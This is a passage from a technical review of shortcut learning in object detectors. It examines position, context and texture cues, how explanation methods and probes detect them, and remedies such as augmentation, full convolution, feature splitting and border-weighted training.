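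Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend a model for use. For models with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected these models, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user specifies.

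These experiments tested classifiers and did not include D-RISE. Petsiuk and colleagues found that D-RISE's maps become unintelligible when the network's weights are random. This shows that the maps depend on what the network learned, but not that they identify the right cue.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of programs that recognise AI-generated pictures, sets a stricter standard. Deleting the area that a map highlights must change the score more than deleting an area chosen by a trivial rule that ignores the model, and the confidence interval for the difference must exclude zero. For an object detector, the trivial rule could be to delete a round patch at the centre of the box, and a map that doesn't change the score more than this patch adds no information beyond the box.

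### Cues without a visible spot

D-RISE can't isolate the effect of absolute position, because the object is in the same place in every masked image. If an unusual position lowers all three weights in the sink example by 20%, the values for basin, tap and wall become 0.97, 0.74 and 0.42. The map looks the same as before once we scale the colours to the highest value. Hiding pixels near the border doesn't isolate the effect either, because the network still adds its padding.

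A cue spread over the whole image is also hard to see in a heat map. Suppose a faint noise pattern adds 3 to the logit, divided evenly over 256 cells, and a cow's head adds 1, divided evenly over four cells. Each cell of the head then contributes 0.25 and each cell of the noise only about 0.01. The map shows a bright head on a dark background, although the noise contributes three times as much in total.

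### Images made to excite one detection

Researchers can also find learned associations by searching for an image that produces a chosen detector output. In *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, Cao and Johnson generated 1,000 images per class by raising the score of one anchor, each time from a different random start. They ran the detector on these images and counted the other objects it found with a confidence above 0.5.

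The other objects in an image depended on the class it was made for, and the association was not always mutual. People appeared in more than 20% of the images made for "bed", but beds rarely appeared in those made for "person". Surfboards and boats were usually below people, while birds and umbrellas were above them. A translation-equivariant detector can also learn these relative positions, so they aren't evidence that the detector uses an object's position in the frame.

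The results are good evidence that the detector has learned which objects appear together, since the procedure did not specify any accompanying objects. It is less certain that the surfboard raises the score for "person", because it may be a by-product of shapes that raise the score for another reason. Erasing the surfboard from the generated image and measuring the person's score again would test this. Cao and Johnson present heavy reliance on context as a hypothesis.

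The generated images also changed with anchor size. Small objects had a clear shape and recognisable surroundings, while the largest were mostly disconnected parts and textures. To test the role of texture, Cao and Johnson replaced the texture of objects in real photographs and left the background unchanged. The class probability fell more for large objects than for small ones, while the boxes barely got worse. This confirms that texture matters more for large objects, but only the generated images support the claim that context matters more for small ones.

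### Decoding position does not show that the head uses it

Islam and colleagues used a probe to read position from frozen classifiers. A probe has its own weights, so its success doesn't show that the next layer uses the same information.

Suppose a cell's feature vector has two channels with the values (5, 5), and a probe calculates the cell's row as 0.6 times the first channel plus 0.8 times the second. The result is 7, and we assume that the probe is right for every cell. To change the row to 2 without changing anything else the features contain, we move the vector along the probe's direction:

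```
x' = x − (7 − 2) · (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5) − (3, 4) = (2, 1)
```

The probe now gives 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2. Here is what happens to the score of two possible heads, compared with simply setting the first channel to zero:

| Head's weights | Original (5, 5) | Row changed (2, 1) | First channel zero (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | 5 | 5 | −15 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The probe is equally accurate for both heads because they receive the same features, but only the second head uses the row. In the first head, the row's effects through the two channels cancel, so changing the row leaves the score at 5. Setting one channel to zero still lowers that head's score by 20, because the channel also carries other information. Removing a channel that contains position can therefore wrongly suggest that a head relies on position.

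In a real network, we also need to check that the intervention worked. Position may be stored in several directions, so we should train a new probe on the altered features. If the probe can still predict the original row, an unchanged score doesn't show that the head ignores position. Changing the features by the same amount in random directions shows how much damage any disturbance of that size causes.

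This applies to the channel removals that Islam and colleagues carried out on street scenes. They ranked the channels using mirrored images, but mirroring also turns every object around, so they repeated the ranking with mirrored filters. Removing the top channels again did more damage than removing random ones, which makes it less likely that these channels merely respond to turned objects. This doesn't solve the problem in the example, because the removed channels may contain information besides position.

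The difficulty is likely to be common if networks store more features than they have channels by using overlapping directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains this hypothesis, which is called superposition. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate such features. They convert each feature vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which a second network reconstructs the original. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses them on images of aircraft. One number might be high whenever an object is near the bottom of the frame, but looking at the images that raise it isn't enough to establish what it does. The paper cites an earlier study of vision models in which researchers call for controlled interventions to support such interpretations.

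### Reading the weights

For a fully connected head, we can also compare the weights for different places. In the four-cell example, the weight from a cow's pixels to the score was 8 in each of the first three cells and 0 in the fourth. Comparing the weights reveals the blind cell, which the scores on a blank image did not reveal. The biases can also reveal a position prior if they are higher in cells where a class appeared more often.

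A large weight doesn't always have a large effect. A weight of 100 on a channel that is always zero does nothing, and multiplying a channel by ten while dividing the weights applied to it by ten leaves the output unchanged. The product of weight and typical activation is therefore a better measure of effect than the weight alone. A convolutional head has no separate weights to compare.

Researchers who change a detector's internal features should measure the effects on the class score and the box separately, since a detector like DETR needs position to place its boxes. They can compare the effect on the class score with that of shifting the frame over a larger picture. Suppose the shift lowers a cow's logit by 0.4. If changing only the position information in the original image's features also lowers it by 0.4, that information can account for the whole drop. If the logit stays the same,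 either the drop has another cause, such as subsampling, or the intervention missed some of the position information.

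## What reduces reliance on shortcuts, and what does it cost?

A remedy helps only if it removes the cue that the detector uses. An accidental mark can be deleted, which worked well for the measuring marks in the thyroid scans. Position and context are harder to remove because every photograph has them. They also carry real information, so a detector that can't use them may become less accurate.

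### Moving objects around the frame

Random shifts and crops put the same object in different places during training, which weakens a link between class and position but doesn't erase it. Suppose a class always appears 800 pixels from the top of photographs that are 1,000 pixels tall, and training uses random crops 640 pixels tall. The object is in view only if the crop starts at least 160 pixels down, so it is always 440 to 640 pixels from the top of the crop, in the lowest third. A crop could put the object near the top only if the photograph showed more of the scene below it.

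Cutting out the object and moving it within the photograph avoids this limit. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26 on COCO with about 11,000 extra images in which they had moved one object by 5% to 40% of the image size. AP on unaltered test images rose from 0.877 to 0.900. This gain doesn't show that position was the problem, because the detector trained without these images already kept 98% of its AP when test objects moved. Training on rotated objects gave the best result on moved objects, and improved results on that test more than on most others, so the benefit may come from more varied training images in general.

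### Changing the convolutions

Full convolution is meant to hide the image border from the network. Kayhan and van Gemert tested it on four classifiers trained on 200 ImageNet classes. They shifted each test image diagonally, one pixel at a time for 64 steps, and averaged the accuracy. They also tried blurring the feature maps before subsampling, the low-pass filter that had made detectors less sensitive to one-pixel shifts:

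| Network | Ordinary | Full convolution | Blur | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.43% | 82.74% | 81.96% | 83.95% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.06% | 85.66% | 83.73% | 86.91% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.36% | 87.92% | 87.50% | 88.93% |
| ResNet-101 | 86.95% | 87.78% | 88.22% | 88.73% |

The two changes improve ResNet-34 by 3.6 and 1.7 points separately and by 4.9 points together. They therefore seem to correct mostly different faults, as expected if one acts on the border and the other on subsampling. With both changes, ResNet-34 also made the same prediction for two random shifts of an image in 91.5% of cases, up from 87.6% without them.

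Full convolution helped most when there was little training data. With 50 ImageNet images per class, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but with the full dataset, accuracy was about the same with or without it. In a task that involves matching small patches from different photographs, it lowered the false positive rate from 0.145 to 0.083 when the training sets were small. On UCF101, a set of 13,000 video clips of human actions, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-34 trained from scratch from 37.0% to 46.9%.

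Hiding position should help more on small datasets, which are more likely to show a class in only a few places by chance. However, Lin and colleagues found that full convolution with zero padding still lets a network use position when the background isn't black. Full convolution also gives border pixels as much influence as central ones, which could explain part of the gain. Detectors usually start from a pretrained backbone, so they may benefit less than networks trained from scratch.

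Full convolution made ResNet-50 15% slower to train. Each layer with a 3 by 3 filter adds two cells to both the width and height of the feature map, so ten such layers would turn a 20 by 20 map into a 40 by 40 one, with four times as many cells to process. In practice, subsampling keeps the growth smaller. Full convolution can also reduce accuracy, as it did in GFocal's head.

Mirror padding, which removed the traffic-light detector's blind band and raised its AP, keeps the feature map at its original size. But Alsallakh and colleagues report that zero padding can make training and inference up to 50% faster than the alternatives. They recommend choosing the padding to suit the images. For example, circular padding works well for panoramas, where the left and right edges meet.

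Choosing an input size that evens out the padding slightly improved five classifiers, and it adds little computation. An input of 641 by 641 pixels has only 0.3% more pixels than one of 640 by 640.

### Heads and position encodings

Detectors seem to lose little accuracy when a convolutional head replaces a fully connected one, since YOLO's mAP hardly changed when its designers made this replacement along with other changes.

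Position encodings need more care, because an attention-based detector uses them to place its boxes. DETR lost 6.4 points of AP without its encodings of the feature-map cells, whereas ViTDet lost none when every window got the same position embedding. Replacing absolute encodings with local or relative ones therefore seems better than removing position information. None of these experiments moved objects to check whether the changed detector relied less on position.

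### Putting objects in new scenes

For context, the most direct remedy is to show the detector familiar objects in unfamiliar scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues' retraining test included this, along with seven other alterations. They trained YOLO26 on COCO's 118,000 training images, either alone or with about 11,000 altered ones of a single kind, for 40 passes over the data. They then tested each version on 990 unaltered photographs:

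| Images added | AP | Misses | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.877 | | |
| Background from another photograph | 0.899 | −17.7% | +36.1% |
| Object shrunk | 0.903 | −21.1% | +22.3% |
| Object enlarged | 0.888 | −8.9% | +26.1% |
| Object rotated | 0.899 | −17.7% | +29.2% |
| Object moved | 0.900 | −18.7% | +23.3% |
| Solid colour background | 0.895 | −14.6% | +21.9% |
| Smooth gradient background | 0.900 | −18.7% | +23.1% |
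| Blurry noise background | 0.904 | −22.0% | +23.0% |

For the first five alterations, AP rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points, misses fell by 8.9% to 21.1%, and predictions rose by 22% to 36%. So the altered images apparently helped on ordinary photographs. But shrinking objects helped slightly more than changing the scene, which suggests that weaker reliance on context isn't the only cause. Training with altered images also took about 9% more steps. Adding 11,000 unaltered copies to the baseline's training data would control for this.

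On test images with swapped backgrounds, the baseline kept 34.6% of its AP. Training on such backgrounds raised that only modestly, to 38.5%. YOLO26 kept 93% in the main ContextShift test, so the two tests must differ in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also report that training on swapped backgrounds improved results on the other alterations by 11.3 points. But the baseline's average includes the swapped backgrounds, its worst result by far, and the retrained version's average leaves them out. On the four tests common to both, the baseline averages 87.2% and the retrained version 88.0%, a gain of 0.8 points.

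### Did false alarms increase?

A detector can miss fewer objects simply by reporting more boxes, as it does when its confidence threshold is lowered, but this usually adds false alarms. Zlotnikov and colleagues don't report the number of false alarms in the retraining test, and it can't be worked out from their AP figures.

In every row of their results, AP and the number of misses per image add up to exactly 1. With swapped backgrounds, for example, AP is 0.899 and there are 0.101 misses per image. This would happen if the test counted one object per image and false detections didn't lower the AP. AP would then equal recall, and the first two columns of the table would give the same information.

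On that reading, the baseline finds 0.877 objects per image, so it makes at least 0.877 predictions per image. A 36.1% increase adds at least 0.32 predictions per image, but only 0.022 per image detect target objects that the baseline missed. The other 0.29 or more could be correct detections of other objects in the photograph, duplicates or false alarms.

If the test instead counted every marked object, the fall in misses would account for all the newly found objects, so nearly all the extra predictions would be duplicates or false alarms. The test is less likely to have counted every object, because COCO images have about seven marked objects each, so 0.123 misses per image would mean a recall of about 98%.

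One could settle this by choosing a separate confidence threshold for each version, so that all produce the same number of false alarms per image, and then comparing the misses. A second training run might also not reproduce the smallest gain in AP, which amounts to 11 of 990 objects if each image has one target.

### When pasting adds a shortcut

Pasting can replace a context shortcut with one based on cut edges, as the experiment with grocery products showed. The risk is high when every pasted item is a target. ContextShift's test images use only backgrounds without detectable objects. If the training images did too, then in those with swapped backgrounds, every pasted edge marked an object and the background itself contained no detectable objects.

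The higher AP on unaltered photographs shows that the retrained detector doesn't depend on such edges, because those photographs have none. The gain on swapped backgrounds is more doubtful, since the test images have the same kind of edges as the training images. Besides the measures that helped in the grocery experiment, pasting some cut-out objects back into their original scenes would be useful, so that a cut edge doesn't indicate an unusual background.

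### Learning from the rare exceptions

Another approach makes better use of photographs in which an object already appears without its usual companion. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues developed it in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020) for classifiers trained on labels without boxes. To find the classes that rely most on a companion, they divide a class's average predicted probability when the companion is present by its average when the companion is absent. If a classifier gives skis an average probability of 0.8 with a person and 0.2 without one, the ratio is 4.

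Such exceptions can be very rare. COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with additional labels, has 2,209 images of skis with a person and only 29 of skis alone.

Singh and colleagues' first method penalises overlap between the heat maps for the two classes, so that the network uses different parts of the image to recognise the skis and the person. It greatly improved accuracy when the companion was absent but sometimes lowered it when the companion was present. They suspect that the area around the companion also contains useful information about the object.

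This led them to a method called feature splitting, which divides the classifier's last feature vector into two random halves:

```
score = W_o · x_o + W_s · x_s
```

When a training image shows skis without a person, the method replaces x_s with its average over the last ten batches of images and leaves W_s unchanged, so the network can learn from this image only through W_o. The loss also weights these rare images more heavily, by a factor of √(2209/29), or 8.7. All other images train both halves, and the finished classifier uses both.

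Context therefore still influences the score. Suppose the x_s half adds 3 to the logit for skis when there is a skier and subtracts 1 when there isn't. If feature splitting raises the contribution of the x_o half from 0 to 2, the score for skis alone rises from 0.27 to 0.73. Adding a skier still raises it to 0.99. Because the method strengthens the local evidence and keeps the context, it should lose little accuracy when the object that usually appears alongside is present.

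A replication casts doubt on the size of the benefit. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021) repeated the experiment on attributes of animals, such as having long legs. Over 16 pairs of attributes, the original results for images without the usual companion average 21.0 mAP with ordinary training and 22.6 with feature splitting. Two pairs account for the whole gain, and neither improved in the replication:

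| Attribute, without its companion | Original paper | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Long legs, without "domestic" | 18.5 to 29.1 | 12.0 to 9.4 |
| Tree, without "tail" | 36.5 to 55.0 | 42.7 to 41.1 |
| Average of 16 pairs | 21.0 to 22.6 | 21.1 to 20.8 |

When the companion was present, the average changed by less than a point in both papers. Feature splitting therefore seems to do little harm, but it doesn't reliably help with these attributes. Unlike attributes, objects such as skis occupy their own region of the image. Detectors also train with bounding boxes, which direct learning towards the object.

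### More training near the border

The drop in quality towards the border needs its own remedy, because it seems to come mainly from differences between the objects there and those in the centre. Zheng and colleagues proposed spatial equilibrium learning, which gives border objects more weight in training. In the version they tested most, an anchor counts as a positive example if

```
IoU ≥ t − γ · α
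```

Here t is the usual threshold, and α rises from 0 at the centre of the image to 1 at the border. With t = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, an anchor needs an IoU of 0.5 at the centre but only 0.3 at the border, so border objects get more positive examples.

These are GFocal's zone precisions before and after the change. The fruit dataset contains photographs of 11 kinds of fruit:

| Zone | Pascal VOC | COCO | Fruit |
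|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost ring | 34.3 to 37.6 | 31.1 to 31.2 | 60.8 to 65.7 |
| Second ring | 39.6 to 40.3 | 37.5 to 37.7 | 69.9 to 69.8 |
| Third ring | 42.5 to 43.8 | 39.4 to 39.5 | 71.2 to 72.0 |
| Fourth ring | 46.6 to 46.9 | 38.5 to 38.3 | 75.3 to 76.2 |
| Centre | 56.1 to 55.4 | 43.8 to 42.9 | 83.8 to 82.7 |
| Whole image | 52.2 to 52.8 | 40.1 to 40.3 | 76.6 to 77.0 |

On Pascal VOC and the fruit images, detection improved by several points at the border and fell by about one point in the centre. On COCO, the variance between zones fell from 16.9 to 14.4, but mostly because detection in the centre got worse. A lower variance can therefore be misleading without the results for each zone.

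Lowering the threshold equally across the whole image also raised AP on Pascal VOC but left AP uneven across zones, so the extra weight near the border matters. A second version multiplies the loss by 1 + γα instead of changing the threshold. With it, the border score of DDOD, another convolutional detector, rose from 38.4 to 40.9, and its centre score also rose. DINO, a detector similar to DETR, gained only 0.3 points at the border.

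This remedy isn't designed to stop a detector from using position, and it could increase that use because the training rule now depends on where an anchor lies. A network that encodes position could learn to give higher scores near the border, which would be a new position prior. Running the detector on blank images before and after the change would help check for this.

### A fixed camera and a moving car

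Whether to remove a cue depends on how stable it will be. Kayhan and van Gemert write that a network should use absolute position if position truly distinguishes the classes. They think the difficulty is keeping networks from learning accidental patterns when data are scarce.

In an invented example, a fixed camera above a road produces 1,000 candidate boxes on the road, half of which hold a vehicle, and 1,000 on the verge, of which 5% do. On a foggy day, 40% of the vehicles and 10% of the other boxes show the same vague grey shape. The shape therefore appears in 200 boxes with vehicles and 50 without on the road, and in 20 with vehicles and 95 without on the verge.

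A detector that has learned these rates gives the shape a score of 200/250 = 0.80 on the road and 20/115 = 0.17 on the verge. A detector that ignores position gives it 220/365 = 0.60 everywhere. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the camera then turns so that the road and the verge swap places in the frame:

| Detector | Camera | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
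| Uses position | As in training | 200 | 20 | 50 |
| Ignores position | As in training | 220 | 0 | 145 |
| Uses position | Turned | 20 | 200 | 95 |
| Ignores position | Turned | 220 | 0 | 145 |

While the camera stays fixed, a detector that ignores position finds 20 more vehicles than one that uses it, but also raises 95 more false alarms. After the camera turns, the detector that uses position misses 200 of the 220 vehicles. An operator who can check the camera's angle may reasonably keep the position cue, but one who copies the same model to many bridges should not.

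A camera on a moving car is an intermediate case. The road usually fills the lower part of the frame, so position still carries some information. But hills and bends change the view, a traffic light moves across much of the frame as the car approaches, and the surroundings change from street to street. Rare cases can matter most, such as a pedestrian on a motorway, whom a detector relying on position and context would be more likely to miss. It makes sense to accept some loss of average accuracy in exchange for fewer misses in unusual places, as long as the extra false alarms don't make the car brake unnecessarily.

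With a fixed camera, the operator can also apply the position prior outside the network. The detector that ignores position gives the grey shape a logit of 0.42. Adding 0.97 on the road and subtracting 1.97 on the verge gives the same scores as before, 0.80 and 0.17. Each correction is the region's log odds of a vehicle minus the log odds over the whole image. If the camera turns, the operator can reset the corrections without retraining the detector. The method works only if the detector's confidences are close to true probabilities and the network hasn't already learned the prior, which the correction would then count twice.
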